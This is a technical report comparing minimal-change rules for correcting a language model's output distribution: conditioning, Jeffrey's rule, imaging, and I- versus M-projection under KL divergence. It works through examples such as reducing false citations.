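# Minimal Change in Model Correction: Conditioning, Jeffrey's Rule, I-Projection and M-Projection Compared

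## Model behavior as a probability distribution, and what a correction asks of it

A minimal-change correction aims to fix one fault in a system and leave the rest of its behavior as it was. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a probability distribution over texts, so this aim can be stated mathematically. A correction replaces the old distribution, P, with a new one, Q, that meets the developer's demand and otherwise stays close to P. The choice of Q depends on what "close" means. Conditioning deletes the unwanted outputs and scales up the probabilities of the others. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, makes the unwanted outputs rarer without deleting them. I-projection and M-projection each pick the acceptable distribution closest to P, but they measure the distance in opposite directions.

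Philosophers studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. In their version, P stands for a person's degrees of belief, and Q for the degrees of belief the person should hold after learning something new. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) adopt the norm that rational agents change their beliefs no more than the evidence requires. They add that the norm provides no concrete guidance until someone decides how to measure the distance between two states of belief. A developer who asks for a fix that "leaves the rest alone" likewise needs to decide how to measure the distance between the model's old and new behavior.

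One real example of the difficulty is the habit OpenAI's models picked up of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "Nerdy", a personality users could select, produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which makes mentions per response nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Training had rewarded the creature words only under the Nerdy prompt, yet as mentions rose there, they rose by almost the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These remedies differ in what else they affect. Retiring the personality removes the setting where most of the goblins appeared, along with everything harmless in it, while the filter targets the words wherever they occur.

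### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and to an end symbol that closes the response, given the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the text already there. A random draw from these probabilities supplies the next token, and the procedure repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

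P(y₁ … yₙ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) · P(end | y₁ … yₙ)

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a distribution over complete strings and derives the next-token probabilities from it. Suppose that after some prompt the token "Yes" has probability 0.6, and that after "Yes" the end symbol has probability 0.7. The one-word response "Yes" then has probability 0.42, and the remaining 0.18 belongs to longer responses that begin with "Yes". The probability that a response has a given property is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that have it.

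A model's next-token probabilities can sum to one at every step and still fail to give a distribution over finite texts, as *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) explains. If the chance of stopping were 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, about 29% of the probability would go to texts that never end. Capping the length of texts prevents this, so the comparison below uses sequences of bounded length, as Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) do in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*.

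All these probabilities depend on the prompt, so a model is strictly a family of distributions, one for each prompt. Users determine how often each prompt appears. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes its prompts from a fixed external distribution. Each prompt has its own ideal corrected distribution, and a single network learns to match these on average. In the paper's translation experiment, the prompts were 5,000 equally likely English sentences, and training could change only their translations.

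Users also determined the 2.5% share of Nerdy responses, so adjusting the model's probabilities would not have changed it directly. Other situations arise in the model's own text, such as when a response contains a metaphor or cites a source. How often these occur depends on the model's probabilities, so a correction can change their frequency.

### A request is a constraint that many distributions satisfy

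A requested correction determines which distributions are acceptable, and usually many are. If a developer bans one response out of a thousand, any distribution over the other 999 is acceptable.

In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) examined two standard training penalties on unwanted tokens. Both penalties reach their optimum when the unwanted tokens have probability zero, regardless of where the freed probability goes. A model that puts all of it on one acceptable token scores as well as one that spreads it over thousands. This freedom affected the generated text even when training also rewarded acceptable tokens. One penalty made repeated words 17 times as frequent on one dataset and 38 times on another, and the other put a stray "??" into 1.1% and 5.4% of the generated texts.

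Requests to make something more likely are just as loose, because two models can satisfy the same request almost equally well and still differ greatly in their other behavior. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) trained the open-weight model Llama3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 edits to its stock of facts. They compared an earlier fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, with their own method, KLOD, which adds terms to hold the other probabilities in place. LocFT-BF scored 99.77 out of 100 on producing the new answers, and KLOD scored 99.70. On preserving the model's old predictions for unrelated prompts, LocFT-BF scored 1.87 and KLOD 44.75, though even KLOD's score means a good deal of collateral change. KLOD also did worse at carrying the new facts over to rephrased questions (47.37 against 55.83).

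So a correction needs a second rule to pick a single distribution from the acceptable ones. Khalifa and colleagues first specify the constraints, then look for the distribution that meets them with the smallest divergence from the original model. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to bans, where many models never produce the forbidden output but only one of them distorts the original least.

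The constraints themselves come in four kinds.

| Request | Condition on Q | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an output | Q(E) = 0 | No response contains a customer's home address. |
| Set its overall rate | Q(E) = e | Half of all generated biographies are about women. |
| Set its rate in one situation | Q(B given A) = r | Of the responses that cite a source, one in four cites a source that does not exist. |
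| Lower an average score | average of s under Q = m | The mean toxicity rating of responses falls from 0.10 to 0.02. |

Bans and overall rates are event constraints, which fix the total probability of some set of outputs. Deciding which outputs belong in that set can be hard. When OpenAI searched its training data for creature words, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Banning a set of outputs means requiring them to occur at a rate of zero. A rate is the average of a score that equals 1 for outputs in the set and 0 for all others, so Khalifa and colleagues can treat all their constraints as averages. In their example, every output must be about sports and half must mention a female character. They call the sports constraint "pointwise" because each output passes or fails it separately, and the female-character constraint "distributional" because no single output can violate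 it.

A required fault rate r within one situation, A, is a context constraint. It can also be written as an average: faulty responses in A score 1 − r, sound responses in A score −r, everything outside A scores 0, and the average score must be zero. This fixes the proportion of faulty to sound responses within A but not how often A occurs, so a model that never enters A satisfies the averaged version trivially. A context constraint is equivalent to an event constraint only when the rate is zero or one. Eva and colleagues note that "B is certain, given A" amounts to a ban on the combination of A with not-B, and by the same reasoning a fault rate of zero within A is a ban on the combination of A with the fault.

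### KL divergence

The usual measure for the second rule is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. With sums over all possible outputs x and natural logarithms, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights for the average.

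Take two outcomes, fault and no fault. Under P each has probability 1/2. Under Q the fault has probability 1/4 and its absence 3/4. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ¼ log(½) + ¾ log(3/2) ≈ −0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131

KL(P‖Q) = ½ log(2) + ½ log(2/3) ≈ 0.347 − 0.203 = 0.144

Here the two directions differ only slightly. If Q bans the fault by giving it zero probability, KL(Q‖P) is log 2, about 0.693, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because the fault still has probability one half under P. Zhang and colleagues chose KL(Q‖P) for their bans for this reason.

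Both directions of the KL divergence are f-divergences, which have the form Σ P(x) f( Q(x) / P(x) ) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t log t gives KL(Q‖P), and f(t) = −log t gives KL(P‖Q).

### What the directions are called

The names are a mess. In machine learning a common convention, which *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) takes from a textbook by Kevin Murphy, calls KL(P‖Q) "forward" and KL(Q‖P) "reverse", where P is given and Q is the distribution to choose. Lal (2025), in *Backpropagation from KL Projections*, attaches "reverse" to the opposite order. Philosophers say "inverse" for KL(P‖Q), and information geometry, which studies distributions as points in a curved space, has names of its own, as in Nielsen, in *What is… an Information Projection?*

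| Source | Chosen distribution first, KL(Q‖P) | Given distribution first, KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| *An Introduction to Variational Inference* | reverse KL, I-projection | forward KL, M-projection |
| Zhang and colleagues | reverse KL | forward KL |
| Khalifa and colleagues | "forward" in one passage, "reverse" in another | forward KL |
| Lal | I-projection | reverse KL, M-projection |
| Eva and colleagues | KL | inverse KL |
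| Nielsen | e-projection | m-projection |

The lower-case "m-projection" has the same formula as the M-projection, but geometers typically project onto a family of models, not onto a set of distributions that satisfy a constraint. Nielsen's example is fitting a Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network, to a target distribution by maximum likelihood. *A Tractable Pseudo-Metric on Non-Parametric Exponential Statistical Manifolds via SPD Geometry* (2026) likewise defines the m-projection onto a parametric family. The kind of set affects which theorems apply. Nielsen states that the m-projection is unique when the set is flat on a logarithmic scale. The constraint sets in the table of requests are flat in a different sense, which is that any mixture of two acceptable distributions is also acceptable. For such sets, his uniqueness result applies to the e-projection.

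From here on, the I-projection is the Q that satisfies the constraint and minimizes KL(Q‖P), and the M-projection is the Q that satisfies it and minimizes KL(P‖Q). This report uses "forward", "reverse" and "inverse" only when discussing a source's wording.

### The target and the trained network

"The corrected model" can mean either the target distribution Q, which the constraint and the second rule determine, or the trained network, which only approximates Q. Khalifa and colleagues deliberately separate defining the target from training the network, so that one can see which step causes a given problem.

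A trained model can fall far short of its target. Korbak and colleagues wanted a translation model to write number words as digits, such as "2" for "two". Their target does this in every translation, by definition. The original model did it in 0.6% of samples, and the trained model in about 70%. The remaining shortfall of about 30 percentage points comes from the training and doesn't count against the target. Until this report discusses training separately, Q means the target.

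### The running example

Suppose a model enters situation A in half of its responses, for example by citing a source, and in half of those responses it makes the fault of citing a source that does not exist. The developer wants to reduce the fault rate within A from one half to one quarter. Here are the base model and three distributions that meet this target exactly.

| | In A, with fault | In A, without fault | Outside A |
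|---|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Cites as often as before | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Rarely cites | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% |
| Nearly always cites | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% |

The model that rarely cites has almost stopped producing the fault, but it has also almost stopped citing anything. The model that nearly always cites produces about as many false sources as the base model did. Any of the three models could also change its responses outside A completely and still satisfy the correction, and the table would not show it.

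*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training a model toward one trait also shifts traits that nobody targeted, an effect it calls spillover. These shifts are hard to predict, and the best predictor was the spillover already measured in other models after the same training on the same data. Measuring the shifts shows a developer how much the model's other behavior has changed. To call that change an error, the developer must first decide what should happen to behavior the correction request did not mention.

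## Banning an output or changing how often it occurs: conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Event constraints, which ban an output or set how often it occurs, are the easy case because nearly every standard measure of closeness, including both directions of KL divergence, gives the same corrected model. Conditioning produces that model for a ban, and Jeffrey's rule produces it for a new rate. However, the correction also makes the model less likely to enter situations where the fault can occur, which the developer may not want, and two rival ideas of minimal change give different corrected models.

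### Conditioning

Let G be the set of permitted outputs. Conditioning the base model on G gives

Q(x) = P(x) / P(G) for every x in G, and Q(x) = 0 for every other x.

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every permitted output by the same factor, 1/P(G), so the ratio between any two of these probabilities stays the same. In the running example, false citations make up 25% of responses and permitted outputs make up the other 75%, so the factor is 4/3.

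| | In A, with fault | In A, without fault | Outside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| P conditioned on no fault | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

To see that this is the I-projection, take any Q that gives the banned outputs zero probability. For a permitted x, P(x) equals P(G) · P(x | G), so

log( Q(x) / P(x) ) = log( Q(x) / P(x | G) ) − log P(G)

Averaging both sides under Q gives

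KL(Q‖P) = KL( Q ‖ P(· | G) ) − log P(G)

The last term is the same for every acceptable Q, and the first term on the right is zero when Q is the conditioned distribution and positive otherwise. Conditioning is therefore the unique I-projection, and its divergence from P is −log P(G), which is log(4/3) ≈ 0.288 here. The divergence is about 0.01 for banning something the model does 1% of the time, and 4.6 for a ban that leaves only 1% of the original probability.

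The same equation gives the KL divergence from the original distribution for any other way of satisfying the ban. Suppose the developer gives all the freed probability to responses with real citations, for a split of 0%, 50% and 50%. The divergence is then 0.347, which is 0.059 more than with conditioning. The extra 0.059 is the KL divergence of this distribution from the conditioned one.

Zhang and colleagues call the conditioned distribution a "minimal targeted update". They define it as the distribution with the smallest KL(Q‖P) from the original model among those that give every unwanted output zero probability. They note that some existing methods already produce it without retraining. These methods use Bayes' rule to steer a model during generation, which amounts to conditioning when the requirement is a strict yes or no.

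The definition specifies where the freed probability goes, which the two penalties on unwanted tokens do not. Training reduces both penalties. Negative likelihood is the average of log Q(x) over the unwanted examples, and unlikelihood is the average of −log(1 − Q(x)) over the same examples.

Zhang and colleagues argue that rewarding the acceptable tokens elsewhere in the text doesn't solve this problem. Negative likelihood can fall without limit as an unwanted token's probability approaches zero, so it can outweigh a bounded reward term. Unlikelihood is bounded, but it still doesn't specify a target for the other tokens at the position where the unwanted token occurred. Their training method uses the conditioned distribution as the target at that position.

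### What conditioning does to everything else

Conditioning preserves the ratios among the outputs that aren't banned by raising all their probabilities in proportion, including those of faulty outputs missing from the banned list. Suppose 25% of outputs contain false citations, but a detector catches only some of them, amounting to 15% of outputs. Banning those raises the share of undetected false citations from 10% to 11.8%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their own method could make similar bad words more common if nobody flagged them.

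The ban also makes the model enter situation A less often. Half of the responses that cited a source were faulty. Conditioning removes them, so the share of responses that cite a source falls from 50% to 33.3%, even though the ban was meant to remove only the fault.

Filtering training data has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues observe that a filter also removes the harmless text around the offending text, so topics that happen to accompany the fault become underrepresented. They cite earlier research in which training on data filtered for toxicity made models worse at predicting text, especially text associated with minority groups. This is only an analogy, because a network trained on filtered data is not a conditioned distribution, but the mechanism is similar.

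A developer can sample from the conditioned distribution by drawing responses from the base model until one is permitted. In the example this takes 4/3 draws on average. The result is exact only if the filter accepts every permitted response with the same probability. If it catches all the false citations but also rejects one in five responses with real citations, the accepted responses cite a source 28.6% of the time instead of 33.3%.

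Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study the same condition for beliefs. In the three-prisoners puzzle, one of their examples, two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will be. The jailer names b. If a simply conditions on "b will be executed", a's chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would have risen just as much had the jailer named c, so a could have raised it without asking. The mistake is to ignore how the jailer chooses. If c is the survivor, the jailer has to name b, but if a is the survivor, the jailer can name either b or c. Conditioning on a report is correct only when the report was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open, and an uneven filter fails the corresponding test.

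### Jeffrey's rule

Conditioning can remove a fault but can't make it half as common. The same problem arises in philosophy when an observation makes something more probable without making it certain. Jeffrey's example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. It looks green to the observer, who concedes that it might be blue or, less probably, violet. Suppose the probabilities of green, blue and violet were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 before the glimpse and are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 after it. The observer has not become certain of any statement about the color, so there is nothing to condition on.

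Jeffrey's rule starts from a partition, which is a division of all the possibilities into cells E₁, …, Eₙ that don't overlap. Each cell receives a new total probability qᵢ, and the totals sum to one. The probability of an individual outcome x in cell Eᵢ becomes

Q(x) = qᵢ · P(x | Eᵢ)

Every probability inside a cell therefore grows or shrinks by the same factor, qᵢ/P(Eᵢ). Philosophers call this property rigidity: Q(x | Eᵢ) = P(x | Eᵢ) for every cell. Suppose the observer thinks that a green or a blue cloth has a 20% chance of being silk and a violet one a 70% chance. The glimpse gives information only about the color, so those three conditional probabilities stay the same. The overall probability of silk still drops, from 40% to 22.5%, because violet has become unlikely.

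*Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1983) reviews Bayes' rule, Jeffrey's rule and Dempster's rule as methods for revising probability judgments given new evidence. Conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one cell of the partition gets a total probability of 1.

Grünwald and Halpern note that Jeffrey's rule is undefined when a cell with zero probability must be given a positive probability, because such a cell has no internal proportions to preserve. A language model's next-token probabilities are rarely exactly zero, so the formula usually applies, but the result may be useless. Raising a kind of output from one in a billion to one in ten multiplies its probability by a hundred million, and the base model's proportions among such rare outputs may be mostly noise.

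Now suppose the developer halves the overall rate of false citations from 25% to 12.5%. The partition has two cells, responses with the fault and all other responses. The second cell grows by a factor of 7/6, from 75% to 87.5%, so responses with real citations rise from 25% to about 29.2% and responses without any citation rise from 50% to about 58.3%. The probability of A, that a response cites a source, falls from 0.50 to about 0.417. The fault rate within A falls from 50% to 30%, rather than to 25%, because fewer responses now cite a source.

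### Why the choice of divergence does not matter here

Both directions of KL divergence pick the same Q for this request, and so does almost every other f-divergence. To see why, split the sum that defines an f-divergence, Σ P(x) f( Q(x)/P(x) ), into the cells of the partition. Within a cell Eᵢ the weights P(x)/P(Eᵢ) add up to one. Because f is convex, the average of its values is never below its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

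Σ P(x) f( Q(x)/P(x) ), summed over x in Eᵢ, ≥ P(Eᵢ) · f( Q(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ) )

The right-hand side contains only cell totals, which the constraint fixes, so no acceptable Q can have a divergence below the sum of these bounds. Jeffrey's rule reaches this sum because it keeps Q(x)/P(x) constant within each cell. If f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments, Jeffrey's rule gives the only Q that reaches it.

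Grünwald and Halpern describe the result for KL(Q‖P) as well known. Eva and colleagues prove the general version for two yes-or-no propositions in a different way, using Lagrange multipliers, the standard calculus method for finding a minimum under constraints. At the minimum, f′(Q/P), the slope of f at the ratio Q/P, is the same for all outcomes in a cell, and from this they infer that the ratios are equal. They also cite a 1982 paper by the two statisticians who reviewed Jeffrey's rule.

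That last step needs strict convexity, which their definition of an f-divergence doesn't require. Both directions of KL have it, as do the other two examples they list, the Hellinger distance and the χ²-divergence. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between Q and P, is also an f-divergence but lacks strict convexity. In the running example, Jeffrey's rule produces a distribution with a total variation of 0.125 from the base model. Moving all 12.5 points from false citations to real ones gives the same distance, even though it leaves the probability of A at 0.50. Under total variation, then, Jeffrey's rule gives a closest distribution, but not the only one.

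A ban has no M-projection, because KL(P‖Q) is infinite for any Q that satisfies the ban. At any fault rate above zero, the M-projection exists and follows Jeffrey's rule, and it approaches conditioning as the rate approaches zero. The inverse KL therefore reproduces conditioning only in this limit, although Eva and colleagues state that every f-divergence, including the inverse KL, does so when the constraint is strict.

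The theorem lets a developer with an event constraint use whichever of these divergences is easiest to compute, but it is less useful for deciding which one is right. Eva and colleagues assume that Jeffrey's rule is the rational response to this kind of evidence and use it to screen candidate measures. Infinitely many measures pass this test, and telling them apart requires a different kind of constraint, such as a context constraint.

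### The partition decides what stays fixed

Jeffrey's rule keeps the proportions inside each cell, so drawing the cells differently gives a different corrected model. The three corrections below all follow the rule exactly and halve the overall rate of false citations.

| Cells and their new totals | In A, with fault | In A, without fault | Outside A | Fault rate within A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty 12.5%, all other responses 87.5% | 12.5% | 29.2% | 58.3% | 30% |
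| Citing a source 25%, not citing 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 50% |
| False citation 12.5%, real citation 37.5%, none 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 25% |

With two cells, one for citing and one for not citing, the developer can halve the number of false citations only by halving all citations, and each remaining citation is as likely to be false as before. The three-cell version keeps the model citing as often as it did and makes its citations more reliable, which is probably what most people would mean by a repair. But the developer also has to specify how often the model should cite a source at all.

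The three rows have KL(Q‖P) values of about 0.048, 0.131 and 0.065. The split into faulty and other responses must have the lowest divergence, because it gives the I-projection when the only constraint is to halve how often the fault occurs, and the other two rows satisfy that constraint along with additional ones. A low divergence is therefore not evidence that the developer chose the right cells.

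Cells can also be too coarse. If one in ten false citations is an invented medical study, that proportion stays the same after Jeffrey's rule halves the probability of the cell containing all false citations. A developer who is more concerned about invented medical studies than about other false citations needs to give them a separate cell.

Once the cells and their totals are fixed, though, describing the outputs inside them in more detail doesn't change the result. In the two-cell version, with faulty and other responses, listing the responses outside A by topic or one at a time leaves the total at 58.3%.

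### Squared Euclidean distance

A more familiar measure of the distance between two distributions is the sum of squared differences, Σ (Q(x) − P(x))². It is not an f-divergence, and minimizing it conflicts with Jeffrey's rule. Under this measure, the smallest change that makes a set of outcomes more probable adds the same amount to each outcome's probability, and the smallest change that makes the set less probable subtracts the same amount from each, stopping at zero.

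The argument for minimizing squared Euclidean distance is better than one might expect. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the norm that an agent ought to minimize the inaccuracy of her beliefs, measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gaps between her probabilities and the truth. Before updating, she can use her old beliefs to estimate how inaccurate each possible set of new beliefs would be. Among the sets that fit the evidence, the one she expects to be most accurate has the smallest squared Euclidean distance from her old beliefs. Leitgeb and Pettigrew conclude that Jeffrey's rule violates the norm.

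Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, replies that the resulting procedure is irrational and that we should therefore reject the Brier score. In his example, which Eva and colleagues retell, someone is confident that the car behind a door is red and that ghosts don't exist, and considers the two questions unrelated. They then glimpse the car and become confident that it isn't red.

Suppose the person starts with a 95% probability that the car is red and a 1% probability that ghosts exist, and the glimpse lowers the probability of a red car to 5%. "Not red, no ghosts" started at 4.95% and "not red, ghosts" at 0.05%. Their combined probability must rise by 90 percentage points, and the Euclidean rule adds 45 to each. This raises the probability of ghosts from 1% to about 45%. Jeffrey's rule leaves it at 1%, because it multiplies both not-red probabilities by the same factor.

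Even if a defender of the Brier score accepts the result about ghosts, the corresponding result for a language model is hard to accept. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the developer bans one that has a probability of 0.25 at some point in a text. The Euclidean rule adds 0.000005 to the probability of each of the others. If 49,000 of those make no sense at that point, their combined probability is now nearly a quarter, and the model writes nonsense there about one time in four. Conditioning would have multiplied their combined probability, which was presumably tiny, by 4/3. The Euclidean rule does even worse when applied to whole responses, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish.

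The Euclidean answer also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. In the running example, halving the fault puts A at 43.75% if "outside A" is one outcome, but at 38.75% if the same responses are split into nine outcomes.

### Imaging

Conditioning on "no fault" is like throwing a bad answer away and asking for another, whereas an editor would correct the answer. Imaging, a rule the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1976, resembles editing. It moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the most similar permitted one, so permitted possibilities keep the probability they had and may gain more.

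*Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats an example from Lewis. Three possible worlds each have a probability of 1/3, and the second world is the one most similar to the third. The agent then learns that the third world is not the actual one. Conditioning gives the first two worlds 1/2 each, while imaging gives the first 1/3 and the second 2/3.

Under imaging, the effect of the ban on false citations depends on which permitted response is closest to the banned one. If it is the same text with a real source in place of the false one, the probabilities of a false citation, a real citation and no citation become 0%, 50% and 50%, and the model cites as often as before. If it is the same text with the citation deleted, they become 0%, 25% and 75%. Conditioning gave 0%, 33.3% and 66.7%. So imaging can preserve the probability of A, but only if the similarity measure counts replacing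 the source as a smaller change than deleting the citation.

Lewis regarded imaging and conditioning as minimal in different ways. Imaging, he wrote, involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds", while conditioning "does not distort the profile of probability ratios" among the possibilities that remain. An f-divergence cannot capture what Lewis valued in imaging, because it compares Q(x) with P(x) at each output separately and ignores which outputs resemble each other. Imaging would count as the smaller change under a measure that multiplies each share of probability by the distance it moves.

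The case for imaging is clearest when most of the model's responses to a prompt are faulty. Suppose the base model gives a falsely sourced answer 90% of the time, gives a properly sourced answer 1% of the time and refuses 9% of the time. Conditioning on no false sources leaves 10% proper answers and 90% refusals, so a developer who wanted a model that cites real sources gets one that mostly refuses. Imaging, with the properly sourced answer as the nearest neighbor of the falsely sourced one, gives 91% proper answers and 9% refusals.

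The same numbers also count against imaging, which has made an output that the base model hardly ever produced 91 times as common. Someone had to decide that this output was the right replacement. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every permitted output by 10. Any distribution that respects the ban must multiply the probability of some permitted output by at least that much, or the probabilities wouldn't add up to one. Conditioning requires a reliable test for the fault, but no judgment about similarity.

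Eva and Hartmann also report an objection, which they attribute to the philosopher James Joyce, that imaging rules are not genuinely evidential because they don't preserve what the agent already knew. On this view, imaging belongs to counterfactual reasoning, which concerns what would be the case if something false were true. Eva and Hartmann leave the question open and note that Lewis himself treated imaging as a possible way to learn from evidence.

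The objection has less force for model correction, because the developer is making the model avoid the fault rather than learning that it does. Conditioning describes the responses the base model gives when it happens to avoid the fault. Imaging describes the responses it would have given on the faulty occasions if it had got them right, which is arguably closer to the purpose of a repair.

### When several repairs are equally close

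A false citation usually has many possible replacements, so imaging needs a way to divide its probability among them. Eva and Hartmann compare two ways. In their example, a diner assigns a probability of 0.2 to tofu and chips, 0.4 to fish and chips, and 0.4 to a rice dish, and then learns that dinner comes with chips. The rice dish is equally similar to the other two dishes.

Splitting its probability evenly gives tofu 0.4 and fish 0.6. The diner no longer thinks fish is twice as likely as tofu, although nothing she learned bears on that comparison. Joyce's alternative, proportional imaging, divides the probability in proportion to what each option already had, which gives tofu 1/3 and fish 2/3.

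If every permitted outcome counts as equally similar to every excluded one, imaging with even splitting becomes the Euclidean rule for a ban, and imaging with proportional splitting becomes conditioning. Choosing between conditioning and proportional imaging therefore means deciding how much similarity should count.

For a language model, proportional imaging keeps the rest of a faulty response and redraws only the citation from the model until the citation names a real source. If we group responses that differ only in their citation, and each group contains at least one permitted response, this procedure conditions on "no fault" within each group and leaves the group's total probability unchanged. That is Jeffrey's rule with a finer partition, so it is also the I-projection under two constraints, that the fault never occurs and that every group keeps its total probability. A developer who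 likes the result of imaging can therefore get it by minimizing KL divergence with the similarity judgments written into the constraints.

Imaging has more trouble with rates between zero and one. The established extension, Jeffrey imaging, mixes two images of the base model, one in which the fault always occurs and one in which it never does, weighted by the desired rate. In the running example, the first image is 100%, 0% and 0%, and the second is 0%, 50% and 50%. If the desired fault rate is 25%, which the model already has, the mixture is 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The probability of A therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.625, although no change was needed.

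Eva and Hartmann found a related defect in Jeffrey imaging with even splitting. If one statement logically implies another, becoming more confident of the first should never make anyone less confident of the second. Jeffrey's rule and the Euclidean rule meet this requirement, but Jeffrey imaging with even splitting does not. In their counterexample, raising the probability of a valid argument's premises from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the probability of its conclusion from 0.90 to about 0.87. They prove that no imaging rule whose shares are fixed independently of the prior probabilities can avoid this. Proportional imaging meets the requirement as long as, for every possibility where the premises hold, the conclusion is true in at least one of the nearest possibilities where they fail.

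A developer who only wants to halve the rate of false citations can avoid the difficulty by replacing the false source with a real one in a randomly chosen half of the faulty responses. The result is 12.5% false citations, 37.5% real citations and 50% no citation, the same distribution that Jeffrey's rule gave with a separate cell for each.

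## Two ways to measure closeness: I-projection and M-projection

The two directions of KL divergence agree on event constraints, but they can disagree when the constraint is on the average of a score that takes more than two values. Suppose a developer gives each response a severity score of 0 if it is sound, 1 if it has a mild fault and 10 if it has a severe one. The base model produces these scores with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so its average severity is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. The developer wants to reduce the average to 0.10.

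Very different repairs satisfy the request. One removes every severe fault and makes mild faults slightly more common. Another, which few developers would accept as a repair, removes every mild fault and leaves the severe ones unchanged.

| | Severity 0 | Severity 1 | Severity 10 | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 0.9000 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 |
| No severe faults | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.0105 | infinite |
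| Only severe faults cut | 0.9090 | 0.0900 | 0.0010 | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
| I-projection | 0.9192 | 0.0786 | 0.0021 | 0.0055 | 0.0086 |
| M-projection | 0.9247 | 0.0726 | 0.0027 | 0.0059 | 0.0080 |
| No mild faults | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0944 | infinite |

All five repairs have an average severity of 0.10. By definition, the I-projection has the lowest KL(Q‖P) and the M-projection the lowest KL(P‖Q). The two projections are close here, but they differ much more when the developer asks for a larger cut in average severity.

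### Deriving the two formulas

Let f(x) be the score of output x, and let m be the average score the corrected model Q must have. The probabilities Q(x) must sum to one, and the sum of Q(x)f(x) must equal m. Lagrange multipliers turn each minimization into one equation per output.

For the I-projection, the derivative of Q log(Q/P) with respect to Q is log(Q/P) + 1. At the minimum this has to be a constant plus a multiple of the score:

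log( Q(x) / P(x) ) + 1 = μ + λ f(x)

Taking exponentials and collecting the constants into Z gives

Q(x) = P(x) exp( λ f(x) ) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) exp( λ f(x) )

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of P. The average score under Q rises with λ, because its slope is the variance of the score, so only one value of λ gives the average m. In the example, λ is about −0.156 and Z is about 0.979. Each extra point of severity multiplies the probability by exp(−0.156), or about 0.855, so ten extra points multiply it by about 0.855^10, or 0.21.

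For the M-projection, the derivative of P log(P/Q) with respect to Q is −P/Q. With the signs absorbed into the constants, the condition at the minimum is

P(x) / Q(x) = λ₀ + λ f(x), and therefore Q(x) = P(x) / ( λ₀ + λ f(x) )

Multiplying the first equation by Q(x) and summing over all outputs gives 1 = λ₀ + λm, which leaves only λ to find. The denominator must also be positive for every output. In the example, λ is about 0.267 and λ₀ about 0.973, so the model divides the probability of sound responses by 0.973, of mild faults by 1.24 and of severe faults by 3.64.

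Each formula multiplies the probabilities of outputs with equal scores by the same factor. If the score takes only two values, it divides the outputs into two cells, the constraint fixes each cell's total probability, and both formulas reduce to Jeffrey's rule.

The two projections differ in how fast the probability falls as the score gets worse. An exponential eventually falls far faster than a reciprocal. Suppose the developer wants an average severity of 0.01 instead of 0.10.

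| | Severity 0 | Severity 1 | Severity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-projection | 0.990 | 0.0100 | about 1 in 800 billion |
| M-projection | 0.991 | 0.0089 | about 1 in 9,300 |

The I-projection nearly eliminates severe faults but leaves slightly more mild ones. Severe faults are almost 90 million times as common under the M-projection, although the average severity is the same. If the scores are right, most developers would surely prefer the I-projection. But if the scorer has mistakenly given harmless responses, such as frank medical advice, a severity of 10, the I-projection almost eliminates those too.

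### What each direction protects

KL(Q‖P) compares how probable an output is under the corrected model and under the base model, averaged over the corrected model's outputs. It is large when the corrected model often writes things that the base model would hardly ever write. KL(P‖Q) is an average over the base model's outputs, and it is large when the corrected model has become bad at predicting them.

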